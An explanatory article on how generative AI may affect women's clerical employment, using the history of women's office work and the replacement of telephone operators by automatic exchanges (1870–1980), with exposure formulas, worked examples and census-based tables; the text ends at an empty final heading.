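# Generative AI, women's jobs and the history of office automation

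## How automation can affect women's and men's jobs differently

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code. The office versions mostly run on language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to continue or answer what a user types. They can draft letters, summarise meetings, copy data out of forms and reply to customers. Clerical workers such as typists, secretaries, receptionists, bookkeepers, payroll clerks and data-entry keyers do these tasks, and in rich countries most of them are women. Economists and labour organisations have therefore asked whether generative AI will displace women more than men.

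The typewriter and the telephone exchange opened office jobs to women in the late nineteenth century, and automatic exchanges and computers later eliminated many of those jobs.

### Where women and men work

Women and men tend to work in different occupations, a pattern known as occupational segregation. A machine that replaces typists but not bricklayers will therefore put mostly women out of work, even if every employer treats women and men alike.

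In January 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 16.4 million people in office and administrative support jobs, its closest category to clerical work. Women held 11.6 million of those jobs, or 71%. They also held 76% of healthcare practitioner and technician jobs, but under 5% of construction and extraction jobs.

A more useful comparison between the sexes is the proportion of working women and of working men who do clerical work, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at 15.1% and 5.6% in 2025. Among women, the proportion was higher at ages 55 to 64 (17.8%) than at ages 20 to 24 (13.9%), while among men it was lower in the older group (4.8%, compared with 7.5%).

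### From tasks to lost jobs

Automation rarely takes over a whole job at once. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes a job as a bundle of tasks. A radiologist, for example, reads X-rays but also talks to patients, manages staff and writes up findings. The review *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual economic model, in which an employer compares the cost of a worker and of a machine for each task and picks the cheaper. As machines improve or become cheaper, they take over more tasks.

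Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. A high score does not mean that the jobs will disappear. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that exposure measures cover what is feasible and omit the economic, legal and social factors that affect whether and how fast employers adopt a tool. Some researchers partly address this with observed exposure, which takes into account whether usage records show people using AI for a task, as well as whether AI could do it.

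Displacement is the loss of a job, or of hiring into a job, because a machine now does the work. For example, an office that stops replacing secretaries when they retire eliminates its secretarial jobs without dismissing anyone. Augmentation is the use of technology to make workers more productive without replacing them.

The same software can eliminate jobs or preserve them. Suppose ten clerks process invoices and a program takes over 40% of the work. The firm now needs only six clerks for the same volume of invoices. But if lower costs bring in two-thirds more business, it needs all ten again, and it may also find new duties for some of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo described these opposing forces for the economy as a whole in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2019. Automation takes tasks away from workers and can reduce the demand for labour even while it raises productivity, whereas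 new tasks in which people have the advantage increase that demand. Workers fare worst when the machine is only slightly better than they were, because the firm saves on wages but gains little that could pay for expansion.

Whether AI assists or replaces a worker also depends on features of the job such as responsibility and face-to-face contact. Complementarity is the degree to which these features make assistance more likely than replacement. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, give the example of engineering calculations. Software can do the computing and drafting, but legal liability and final approval limit how far it can replace the engineer. They used a language model to sort work tasks in 124 countries by whether technology would mainly substitute for labour or augment it. The model labelled clerical work mostly as substitution, while care and professional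 work leaned towards augmentation. These labels are the model's judgements about what is feasible, and for around half of the exposed tasks both outcomes were plausible, depending largely on how employers organise the work.

Automation can also affect people already in a job differently from those who reach working age later. When a trade disappears, later entrants may suffer little harm because they can train for other work, while existing workers may suffer lasting harm because their skills have lost value. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that automating the work of American telephone operators did not reduce the overall employment of later groups of young women, but that a decade later the existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. Studies of the two groups can therefore reach opposite conclusions about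 the effects of automation.

### Four meanings of "women are hit harder"

People who say that automation hits women harder may mean any of four things:

- women's jobs have a higher average exposure than men's
- a larger share of women than of men work in the most exposed jobs
- women lose more jobs
- a woman who loses her job loses more by it than a man who loses his.

The first two are about scores, which a researcher can calculate before anyone has lost a job. The other two require records of what happened to people.

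Average exposure comes from a short formula. Give each occupation *i* an exposure score *s*. Let *w* be the share of all working women who are in that occupation, and *m* the share of all working men. Then:

**Exposure gap = Σᵢ (wᵢ − mᵢ) × sᵢ**

For each occupation, the formula subtracts the men's share from the women's share and multiplies the difference by the occupation's score, then adds up the results. A positive total means that women's average exposure is higher. Women and men in the same occupation get the same score, so the whole gap comes from segregation. *Inteligencia artificial y empleo en España* (2025), a study of Spanish provinces, applies the same logic to industries, giving each industry one score so that only the employment weights differ by sex. The method cannot detect differences within an occupation, for example if the women in an accounts department do most of the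 data entry and the men do most of the client visits.

An invented economy with four kinds of work shows how the formula behaves.

| Occupation | Score | Share of women | Share of men | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 0.8 | 20% | 5% | +0.120 |
| Care and teaching | 0.3 | 45% | 15% | +0.090 |
| Manual | 0.1 | 15% | 50% | −0.035 |
| Professional | 0.6 | 20% | 30% | −0.060 |
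| **Total** | | | | **+0.115** |

Women's average exposure score is 0.43 and men's is 0.315, a gap of 0.115. Clerical work accounts for the largest part of the gap, but care and teaching add nearly as much despite their low score, because many more women than men work in them. If a highly exposed job is one that scores above 0.7, only clerical work qualifies. It employs 20% of women and 5% of men, so by this definition women are four times as likely as men to have a highly exposed job.

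Now suppose a better language model comes out and the researchers raise the score for professional work from 0.6 to 0.9, while everyone stays in the same job. The averages become 0.49 for women and 0.405 for men, so the gap narrows to 0.085. The share of people in highly exposed jobs changes much more, because every professional crosses the 0.7 line at once. That share is now 40% for women and 35% for men, so the four-to-one ratio has almost disappeared, although more women are highly exposed than before. The ratio depends heavily on how the researchers score professional work.

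Scores for how exposed jobs are to generative AI vary widely. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine language models rate the same tasks. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Professional and managerial jobs ranked high, and women and men had equal scores on average. The mix of jobs women and men hold matters as much to the comparison as the scores do. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reports that women are more exposed than men in most countries, but that the gap tends to reverse where many women work in agriculture.

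The two score-based meanings can also give opposite results. If professional work stays at 0.9 but clerical work falls to 0.65, women still have the higher average, 0.46 against about 0.40. But men are now more likely to be in a job above 0.7, because only professional work scores that high, and it employs 30% of men and 20% of women. The reverse happens if we return to the original scores and raise manual work from 0.1 to 0.5, as cheap and capable robots might do. Men's average rises to 0.515, above women's 0.49, while women remain four times as likely to be in a job above 0.7.

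Neither measure shows whether women or men would lose more jobs. Suppose the invented economy has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, with the original scores. If employers cut only a tenth of clerical jobs, 20 women and 5 men lose their jobs. If they cut only a tenth of professional jobs instead, 20 women and 30 men do. Women's average exposure is higher than men's in both cases.

Women and men can lose jobs at different rates even when their work is equally exposed to AI. In the King's College London report *When AI Met Gender*, Seo and Chung (2026) argue that employers who adopt AI first cut "outsider" jobs, meaning part-time, fixed-term, low-paid and gig work, and that women hold more than their share of these. They also argue that employers see work traditionally done by women as mere support, and so as easier to replace completely. The report is theoretical and does not measure how many jobs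 disappear for these reasons. But it covers differences in contract between people with the same job title, which an occupational score leaves out.

The harm from each lost job is a separate question. It depends partly on adaptive capacity, a worker's ability to cope with job loss, which is affected by factors such as savings, transferable skills, age and local job openings. Suppose that 20 women each spend three months out of work and 5 men each spend two years. Women have lost four times as many jobs, but the men have lost 120 months of work in total and the women 60. If the durations were swapped, women would have lost both more jobs and more months of work. Measuring the harm from job loss therefore requires following the same people over time and recording their later pay as well as their time out of work.

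### How automation changes bargaining power

Automation may change the bargaining power of workers in an exposed occupation even if most of them keep their jobs. Bargaining power is workers' ability to obtain better pay or conditions, alone or through a union, because employers cannot easily replace them. Automation lowers it when a machine, or a person with less training, can do their work. For example, a strike by clerks costs an employer less if the software keeps running without them. Automation raises bargaining power when it takes over the simple part of a job and leaves work that few people know how to do.

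*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American occupations in which computers took over many routine tasks. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks lost basic recording work and kept the harder problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks lost the tasks that had required training, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Across 303 occupations, pay tended to rise and employment to fall where automation removed the less expert tasks, and the reverse tended to happen where it removed the more expert ones.

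Autor and Thompson explain this by the supply of qualified people. When a job becomes harder, fewer people can do it and they can ask for higher pay, whereas newcomers enter a job that becomes easier and its pay falls. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because more productive clerks met all the demand. A higher average wage also does not mean that the clerks of 1980 did well, because average pay would rise if the less skilled left and the more skilled stayed, even if nobody got a raise.

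For clerical workers who use language models, much therefore depends on which tasks the software takes over. A payroll clerk who hands over routine entries and spends the day on disputed cases resembles the accounting clerk. A customer-service clerk who once needed years of product knowledge but now reads answers from a screen is more like the inventory clerk. Both comparisons assume that the remaining tasks still require a person in that occupation. If software can do those tasks too, the scarcity of the clerk's skills no longer protects her pay.

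## How typewriters and telephone exchanges created jobs for women, 1870–1920

In the middle of the nineteenth century almost all office clerks were men. The 1861 census of England and Wales counted 91,733 male clerks and 279 female ones. Most clerks worked in small counting-houses. *The Feminisation of Clerical Work 1870-1914* (McKenna, 1987) compares the clerk's position to that of a servant who gave his master loyal service and expected security in return. Many clerks believed that they would one day be employers.

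American women got an early opening in office work during the Civil War, when the Treasury was short of men and hired women to sort and package bonds and currency. Francis Spinner, the official in charge, said in 1869 that some of the women did more and better work for $900 a year than many men did for twice that (quoted in Davies, *Woman's Place Is at the Typewriter*). A practical typewriter went on sale in the 1870s, but most businessmen thought it unnecessary until the 1880s, when manufacturers began to sell it in large numbers.

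### From male clerks to female typists

*Women's Occupations Through Seven Decades* (Hooks, 1947) uses the US census to count women in general office jobs: stenographers (who took dictation in shorthand), typists, secretaries, office machine operators and clerks. Their number grew almost twentyfold in the 1880s. In England and Wales, it roughly tripled in the same decade, according to census figures given by McKenna.

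| Census year (US / England and Wales) | Women in US office jobs | Women's share | Women clerks, England and Wales | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 / 1871 | 930 | 3% | 1,446 | 1% |
| 1880 / 1881 | 2,315 | 4% | 6,420 | 3% |
| 1890 / 1891 | 45,553 | 21% | 18,947 | 5% |
| 1900 / 1901 | 104,450 | 29% | 57,736 | 11% |
| 1910 / 1911 | 386,765 | 37% | 124,843 | 18% |
| 1920 | 1,038,390 | 50% | – | – |

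The two countries grouped office jobs differently, and the British figures leave out the civil service, so the trends are easier to compare than the levels.

Women's share rose much faster in some office jobs than in others. According to Davies, women were 40% of American stenographers and typists in 1880 and more than three-quarters in 1900. Among bookkeepers, cashiers and accountants, their share rose from under 6% to 29% over the same twenty years. The Women's Bureau's *100 Years of Working Women* lists 567,784 female stenographers and typists in 1920, almost as many as the 622,877 women teachers.

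Hooks concluded that women did not replace men in offices but found entirely new openings. This fits figures in the Office Museum's *Early Clerical Workers*, which imply that the number of male clerical workers in the United States rose from about 72,000 in 1870 to 1.44 million in 1920. But some employers did replace men with women. Davies cites a New York merchant who replaced a bookkeeper earning $1,800 a year with a woman earning $500. The totals also don't show how many more men offices would have hired if no women had been available.

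### Why employers hired women

Historians agree that offices needed far more clerks after the Civil War because growing companies had more letters to write and records to keep. They disagree about why so many of the new clerks were women and how much the machines contributed to this.

Davies points out that low pay alone cannot explain why employers turned to women when they did, because women had always been cheaper to employ than men. She argues that employers ran short of educated men. A man who could spell, write legibly and do arithmetic could often become a manager or a lawyer instead of a clerk, and the number of lawyers nearly tripled between 1870 and 1900. Meanwhile, more girls than boys were finishing high school. Women's share of students at private commercial schools rose from 4% in 1871 to 32% in 1894–95, and by 1902–03 girls were the majority in the commercial courses of public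 high schools.

In Davies's account, the typewriter only made it easier for women to enter clerical work. Their numbers were rising in all kinds of clerical jobs, including those that did not involve typing. Typing had no history as men's work, so nobody could object that a woman typist was operating a man's machine. Claims that women were naturally dexterous and tolerant of routine came later.

Rotella (1981), in *The Transformation of the American Office*, gives technology a larger role. She found that changes in the sex composition of clerical work closely matched the timing of new office methods, which included both machines and the division of work into routine tasks. She explains this by firm-specific skills, which are useful to only one employer. An old-style clerk spent years learning how his firm kept its books and dealt with its customers. An employer would hesitate to teach all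 this to a young woman whom he expected to leave when she married. But she could learn typing at school, at her own expense, and use it in any office from the first week.

The evidence from jobs without typewriters counts less against Rotella than against someone who credits the typewriter alone, because billing and filing were also broken into simple tasks. The slow change in bookkeeping fits her theory too, if bookkeepers needed to know more about the firm. But it fits Davies equally well, because bookkeeping, unlike typing, was an established male job. Sharon Hartman Strom's chapter *Machines Instead of Clerks* (National Research Council, 1987) also links women's entry into bookkeeping with technology, but over a later period, 1910 to 1950. Women first outnumbered men among American bookkeepers, accountants and cashiers in the 1930 census.

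Clerical pay fell compared with factory pay between 1890 and 1930, although employers' growing need for clerks should, on its own, have raised it. In *The Historical Evolution of Female Earnings Functions and Occupations*, Goldin (1980) explains the fall by changes in the supply of women workers. In her model, women chose between factory and office according to how long they expected to work and how much they valued education for its own sake. Goldin found that such supply factors also account for a sizeable part of the faster growth of women's clerical employment. This supports Davies on the importance of schooling, but it does not rule out Rotella's explanation, because simpler office tasks would also have let more women compete for the jobs.

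Employers' ideas about suitable work affected which office jobs women got. In later work, Goldin describes firms that refused to hire women for some occupations and men for others. She proposes that men opposed women's entry into certain jobs, and that they lose their reason to object when women have credentials that anyone can check. A typing test seems to be such a credential. In England, McKenna found few women clerks at mines or factories and many at dealers and shops. He suggests that people thought dealers and shops were more refined places to work, but adds that these businesses faced stiff competition and may simply have wanted cheap clerks.

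### How an operator connected a call

The telephone created a second large office occupation for women. The first operators were boys and men. In Boston, the telephone company hired a woman in 1878 after customers complained that the men were gruff, according to Mass Moments' *Telephone Operators Strike*. By 1910 women were 90% of American operators, and between 1900 and 1920 their number rose from 15,327 to 178,379, according to Hooks.

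The lines of up to 10,000 subscribers ran into a local exchange and ended at a switchboard, a panel of sockets called jacks. A local call went like this:

1. The caller rang the exchange, and a signal on the switchboard told the operator which line wanted attention.
2. She answered with "Number please?" and the caller gave the number.
3. She used a cord with plugs to join the caller's line to the jack of the line the caller wanted.
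4. If that line belonged to another exchange, she sent the call over a trunk line, a wire between exchanges, to an operator there who completed the connection.
5. When the conversation ended, she pulled out the plugs and the lines were free again.

Automatic exchanges would later do all of this for local calls. Until then, more telephones required more operators, and the work became harder as the network grew. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that each new subscriber could be connected to every existing one. With *N* subscribers there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs, or almost 50 million for an exchange of 10,000. In a big city, more calls had to pass through several switchboards.

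Operators worked fast and under close watch. Mass Moments describes how employers tested applicants' height, weight and arm length, banned operators from talking to each other, and put them on "split trick" schedules of two shifts a day with three unpaid hours between them. Supervisors punished small mistakes with detention, as in a school.

### Pay, marriage and short careers

These jobs attracted women mainly because the alternatives were worse. Davies reports that in Boston in 1883, women bookkeepers earned an average of $6.55 a week and copyists $6.78, while most women in manufacturing earned no more than $5. A few skilled factory workers did better, such as makers of buttonholes for men's shirts, who could earn $10. Office hours were shorter, and office work had higher status than factory work, shop work or domestic service.

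Office work could also pay better than teaching. In 1912 the school superintendent of Council Bluffs, Iowa, estimated that three years after high school, a young woman who had taken the business course would earn about $660 a year, while one who had become a teacher would earn $450 at most. He estimated $840 for a man who had taken the same business course. His figures cover only one city, and he was using them to argue for the business course.

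Few women stayed in these jobs long. In 1920, by Hooks's figures, more than a quarter of women in clerical jobs were under 20 and only 4% were 45 or older. About 9% were married, compared with 23% of all working women. Telephone exchanges lost up to 40% of their operators in a year. Operators were only about 2% of working women in 1920, but Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that, because turnover was so high, nearly 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point between 1910 and 1940.

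Some employers had marriage bars, which meant that they dismissed women who married, refused to hire married women, or did both. Goldin (1988), in *Marriage Bars*, dates these rules from the early 1900s to about 1950 and finds that at their height they affected 75% of local school boards and more than half of all office workers. Her data on firms come from 1931 and 1940, so the office figure may well overstate how common the bars were before 1920. Firms with bars tended to promote from within and to raise pay with length of service. If pay rises with service even when the work does not improve, an employer saves money by replacing an experienced typist with a beginner.

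AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, had no marriage bar, formal or informal, according to Feigenbaum and Gross. Its operators still left in large numbers, so marriage bars cannot fully explain short careers. Many women stopped working when they married even without a bar, and the strain of switchboard work probably led others to quit.

### The New England strike of 1919

High turnover makes it hard to build a union, because members keep leaving. Boston's telephone operators still built one from 1912, with help from the Women's Trade Union League, which brought working women together with wealthier supporters. Early gains included an eight-hour day and paid holidays, according to *Boston History Trail Honors IBEW Sister Julia O'Connor* (2025), an article in The Electrical Worker, the newspaper of the electrical workers' union to which the operators belonged.

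During the First World War the US government took control of the telephone companies and put Postmaster General Albert Burleson in charge. After the war he refused to discuss a new contract with the operators or let the company do so. The operators wanted 60% more pay and the top rate after four years of service instead of seven. The Coolidge Foundation's *Telephone Strike Statement* (1919) records that on 14 April 1919 the governor of Massachusetts, Calvin Coolidge, warned Burleson of "most serious damage to all the business interests" of the state. The next day about 8,000 operators walked out across New England, led by Julia O'Connor, a former operator.

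The company could not run the exchanges without its operators. Hunter (1919) reports in *The Telephone Strike*, an account in a radical union magazine, that the company offered strike-breakers $8 a day, which was an operator's minimum weekly pay. College students and society women took some of the places, but there was still almost no service. Male telephone workers joined the strike after a day or two. Hunter says there were 12,000 of them, while When and Where in Boston's *New England Telephone Operators' Union Strike begins* gives 12,000 as the total number of strikers, a third of them men.

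Burleson gave way within a week. By Hunter's account, the operators won half of what they had asked for, with the minimum weekly wage rising from $8 to $10 and the maximum from $16 to $19. The Electrical Worker gives their raise as $3 to $4, but Hunter, writing that summer, says the male electrical workers got that amount. The operators also won changes to the split shifts and a guarantee of their right to organise. Telephone charges rose on 1 May to cover the cost of the settlement.

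The strikers' employer had no machines to replace them, and businesses across the region lost money every day the switchboards stood idle. But the operators also had unusual public support. Cab drivers and hotel workers refused to serve strike-breakers, and the largely Irish police force arrested none of the picketers, many of whom were also Irish, according to GBH's *The More Things Change* (2016).

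A second strike in 1923 failed, even though most exchanges in the region still depended on operators. The strikers wanted a flat raise of $5 a week, which would have brought the maximum weekly wage to $27. *Phone Girls in Grim Fight Against the Bell Combine* (Simons, 1923) reports that service almost stopped in several cities, but that many Boston operators kept working because their local union had fallen out with O'Connor. Operators were hard to replace, but this gave them bargaining power only when enough of them stopped work together.

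Mass Moments adds that the 1919 strike convinced the company to depend less on operators. The strike may have strengthened the case for automatic exchanges, but AT&T's engineers had already recommended them for large cities in 1917.

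## The replacement of telephone operators by automatic exchanges, 1920–1980

Automatic exchanges let callers connect local calls without an operator. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first one in 1889, allegedly because a competitor's wife worked at the local switchboard and was diverting his calls. In later versions, the caller turned a dial once for each digit. Each turn sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of switches until a circuit joined the two telephones.

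AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32% of the telephones in its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The company converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

### Why it took ninety years

In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used AT&T's internal records to explain the delay. Part of the reason was technical. Small independent companies bought Strowger's equipment early, especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard day and night. AT&T began its own tests in the early 1900s, but the equipment did not save money or improve service. AT&T's engineers first recommended dial in 1917, and only for large cities with several exchanges.

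The rest of the telephone business also depended on operators. They timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who did not know a number. In a large city, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but they could not dial a name on a dial that had only digits. AT&T therefore printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name. It also had to supply new telephones and directories, train repair staff, teach the public to dial and persuade regulators to approve new prices.

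Feigenbaum and Gross put this argument into a simple model. A firm carries out several activities, such as billing and directory enquiries. Each has a task of its own and also relies on one shared task, connecting calls. Automating either task lowers the activity's cost by α/2. If both tasks use the same method, whether manual or automatic, they fit together better, which saves a further β. Leaving aside the price of the machines, the cost of each activity depends on what the firm automates:

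- nothing: 1 − β
- only the connecting of calls: 1 − α/2
- everything: 1 − α − β.

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The manual system costs 0.85. Automating only the connecting of calls raises the cost to 0.90, because the machines do not fit the rest of the business. Automating everything lowers the cost to 0.65, but the firm must also pay for new equipment and methods in every activity. Feigenbaum and Gross did not estimate α or β for AT&T, so the model illustrates their explanation but does not test it.

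The size of each local network explains much of the delay after 1919. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers, so automation saved far more in big cities. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the data had at least some dial service, compared with 31% of cities ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of smaller ones. Since more than two-fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940, many exchanges were not automated until the equipment improved or the community grew.

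AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly does not seem to have caused the delay. Regulators let it earn a return on its capital, which gave it a reason to buy expensive equipment and then ask to raise its charges. Britain and Australia both opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912. Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976 and Australia in 1991. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows how fast competing companies would have moved.

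### Labour costs, turnover and strikes

AT&T's records show that labour was one reason it automated. In the late 1910s its managers complained of rising wages and a shortage of suitable operators, as well as the complexity of large networks. Turnover was so high that the company had to recruit thousands of women a year just to keep the same number of operators. According to an internal memo of 1930, AT&T would need most of the young women in American cities within a few years if the network kept growing at the same rate. The company's own rules had made the shortage worse. For example, it hired no Black operators until after 1940.

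The pressure to adopt dial, however, seems to have come from AT&T's own need for more operators. Local labour shortages do not explain which cities got dial first. Feigenbaum and Gross found that before a city changed over, the proportion of working young women who were operators was growing quickly, but young women's employment rate was not rising. Cities where more young women had jobs were also no more likely to change.

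Strikes had at most a small influence on the switch to dial. Feigenbaum and Gross found that a past strike made no clear difference to whether a city had dial by 1940 or to how soon the city adopted it. Cities where operators had a union by 1920 were 8.6 percentage points more likely to have dial by 1940 than otherwise similar cities, but they did not clearly adopt it sooner. A city's population had nearly ten times the explanatory power of any other factor. The 1919 strike may still have affected decisions in New England, and a national comparison could miss that effect.

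### How many operators lost their jobs

AT&T's engineers predicted in 1917 that dial service would eliminate 70–80% of operators' jobs in large cities. The remaining operators would handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. Nationally, the number of operators kept rising through the 1920s because Americans were making many more calls.

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
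| Operators in the telephone industry | 73,030 | 134,630 | 182,040 | 152,700 |
| Share who were white, US-born women aged 16–25 | 71.8% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 27.8% |
| Share who were married | 7.6% | 11.9% | 22.7% | 40.3% |
| Operators at private switchboards in other industries | 2,400 | 5,740 | 22,830 | 41,170 |

These figures come from Feigenbaum and Gross, who left out farm households and girls under 16. That may be why their total for 1920 is lower than Hooks's. Operators held 2.1% of women's jobs in 1930, slightly more than in 1920. The job employed a larger share of the youngest workers. Among working white, American-born women aged 16 to 20, 4.5% were telephone-industry operators in 1920 and 1.3% in 1940.

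The industry had 16% fewer operators in 1940 than in 1930. The table implies that the number who were young, white, American-born women fell much more sharply, from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of all other operators rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. Telephone companies were hiring far fewer beginners and relying on older, more experienced women for the calls that still needed an operator.

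Women lost more jobs in the industry than men did. Between 1927 and 1937 the number of women employed by telephone companies fell by 16%, from 243,470 to 203,440, while the number of men fell by less than 2%. The Depression accounts for some of this, but the number of calls rose by 6% over the decade. After a city changed to dial, its telephone company employed more female clerks, but also more mechanics and electrical engineers, who were nearly all men. Occupational segregation therefore affected the new jobs as well as the old ones. Women held about 95% of operators' jobs and under 1% of electrical engineers' jobs.

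### Comparing cities before and after dial

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that changed to dial at different times, because national totals mix the effect of dial with the effects of the Depression and rising school attendance.

The two economists first had to find out when each city switched to dial. AT&T had no complete list, because its regional companies made these decisions separately. They found an AT&T document from 1937 that covered cities of over 50,000 people. For other places they searched digitised newspapers and reviewed more than 26,000 pages. Local papers nearly always reported the change, since readers needed to know when to start dialling. This gave them 688 cities that had dial before the census of April 1940.

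Their main analysis covers 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had converted to automatic exchanges by 1940. A city of this size usually converted all at once. Technicians cut the wires from the manual switchboards and connected them to the new equipment in a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday. Large cities converted one exchange at a time over several years, so they have no single date for a before-and-after comparison.

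Feigenbaum and Gross took employment figures for each city from the full censuses of 1910 to 1940. The basic calculation, called difference-in-differences, is:

**Effect of dial = (after − before, in cities that changed) − (after − before, in cities that did not)**

The second bracket removes trends that affected all cities. The method assumes that, without dial, employment would have followed the same trend in both groups of cities. This would be wrong if, for example, big cities were growing faster and also got dial sooner. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore allowed trends to differ by city size. They also checked that rates of employment, marriage and school attendance had followed similar trends before cities switched to dial, and adjusted for forecasts of local job growth. Some of the timing looks close to accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar manufacturing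 town ten miles away, switched in 1939.

When a city changed to dial, the number of young operators immediately fell by 50–80% and did not recover. Nearly 2% of the jobs held by the city's young women disappeared. "Young women" here means white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mostly recruited.

### What later entrants did instead

Young women who reached working age after the change to automatic exchanges were about as likely to have a job as those before them. The estimated effect on their employment rate was a rise of 0.03 percentage points. They were also no more likely to be married or still at school.

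The mix of jobs held by young women changed. The table shows the estimated effect, in percentage points, of dial service on the share of working young women in each occupation. An asterisk marks estimates that chance could easily explain.

| Occupation | Ages 16–25 | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 | +0.49* | +0.55 |
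| Restaurant workers | +0.81 | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.12* | +0.11* |
| Other office clerks | −0.26* | −0.21* | −0.31* |

The new generation as a whole found work after automation, but some of its youngest members found worse jobs than they might have had. Women in their early twenties often went into secretarial work, which paid about as much as the switchboard, while teenagers more often went into restaurants, which paid less. The usual pay of the occupations held by workers aged 16 to 20 was about 2% lower after automation, while for those aged 21 to 25 it hardly moved.

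The near-zero estimate for overall employment is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 percentage points to a rise of about 0.9, so it does not quite rule out a loss of employment as large as the loss of operators' jobs, which was 0.66% of all young women, including those who did not work. The growth of other occupations is stronger evidence that the jobs were replaced. Secretarial and restaurant work grew by much more than the roughly 0.18 and 0.06 points they would have gained if the women who would have been operators had spread across occupations in proportion to their size.

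Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries or typists before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take patient notes. Dial service itself probably did not create these jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that it saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone, and telephone charges usually went up. Employers may have already wanted such workers but been unable to compete with the telephone company for them. This explanation fits the data, but nobody recorded why employers hired.

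Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear sign in the 1940 census, the first to ask about wages, that young women had to accept lower wages to find work, but they cannot rule out a wage change of 10% in either direction. They also found no sign that young white women pushed other groups out of secretarial or restaurant work.

### What happened to the operators themselves

To find out what happened to women who were already operators, the economists Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow individuals from one census to the next. Researchers normally do this by matching names, birthplaces and ages, but this fails for most women because an operator listed under her maiden name in 1920 may appear under her husband's name in 1930. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census and marriage records to their ancestors' profiles. A descendant who knows whom an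 operator married can connect records that automated matching would miss.

They started with 96,183 operators from the 1920 census and 61,110 from the 1930 census. Just over a third had a profile on the website, and about half of those also had a link to the next census. This left 16,253 women followed from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. For about three-quarters of the operators, they also found working women in the same neighbourhood who had the same marital status and family background and were within five years of the same age. The calculation was:

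**Effect on operators = (operators − neighbours, in cities that changed) − (operators − neighbours, in cities that did not)**

Comparing each operator with her neighbours removes the effect of local conditions, such as a factory closing. The second bracket removes the usual differences between operators and other working women.

The next table gives the effects of dial ten years later, in percentage points, by the woman's age at the first census. An asterisk again marks estimates that chance could explain.

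| Ten years later | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −8.1 | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
| Working at all | −3.6 | −2.8* | −3.2* | −7.5 |
| In a lower-paying occupation, if working | +10.1 | +6.2* | +18.6 | +6.1* |

Most operators would have left the switchboard within ten years anyway. In cities without dial, they were only about 24 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be telephone-industry operators a decade later. Dial reduced that difference by about a third. More than half of the operators displaced by dial who had been 26 or over were no longer working.

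Few women moved to another job in the telephone industry or to a private switchboard. Those who were still working were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than the ones they would have held without dial. This figure is based on women's median pay in each occupation in 1940, because earlier censuses did not record wages, so it does not include any pay cut within an occupation. It also excludes women who had stopped working.

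A 1933 Women's Bureau report, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. After a year, the telephone company had taken back 18 of them and 33 had found work in other industries, including ten in shops and eight in clerical jobs. The other 27 were apparently not working. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time, and many earned less than before. A census taken every ten years would not show such temporary unemployment.

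### Why the two groups fared differently

Younger women could train for other work, such as typing, but experienced operators had skills that were hard to use elsewhere. In most cities one company ran the telephones, so experienced operators could not take those skills to a rival.

High turnover also protected many of the younger operators. Preparing a city for dial usually took two to three years. If 40% of operators left each year, only about a fifth of those present when preparations began would still be there three years later. But the women who stayed were more likely to have made a career of the job. Few jobs at that time offered women the chance of a career, so losing this one harmed them more.

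The two results also cover different groups, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. The figures for incumbents cover only women who had been operators, while those for later entrants cover all young women in a city, of whom little more than 1% were operators at any one time. If dial had made the women who would have become operators 4 percentage points less likely to work, the employment rate of all young women would have fallen by only about 0.05 points, far too little for the city comparison to detect. Some of the women who would have become operators may therefore have suffered too, although the growth of secretarial and restaurant work suggests that most found jobs.

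### Could the results mislead?

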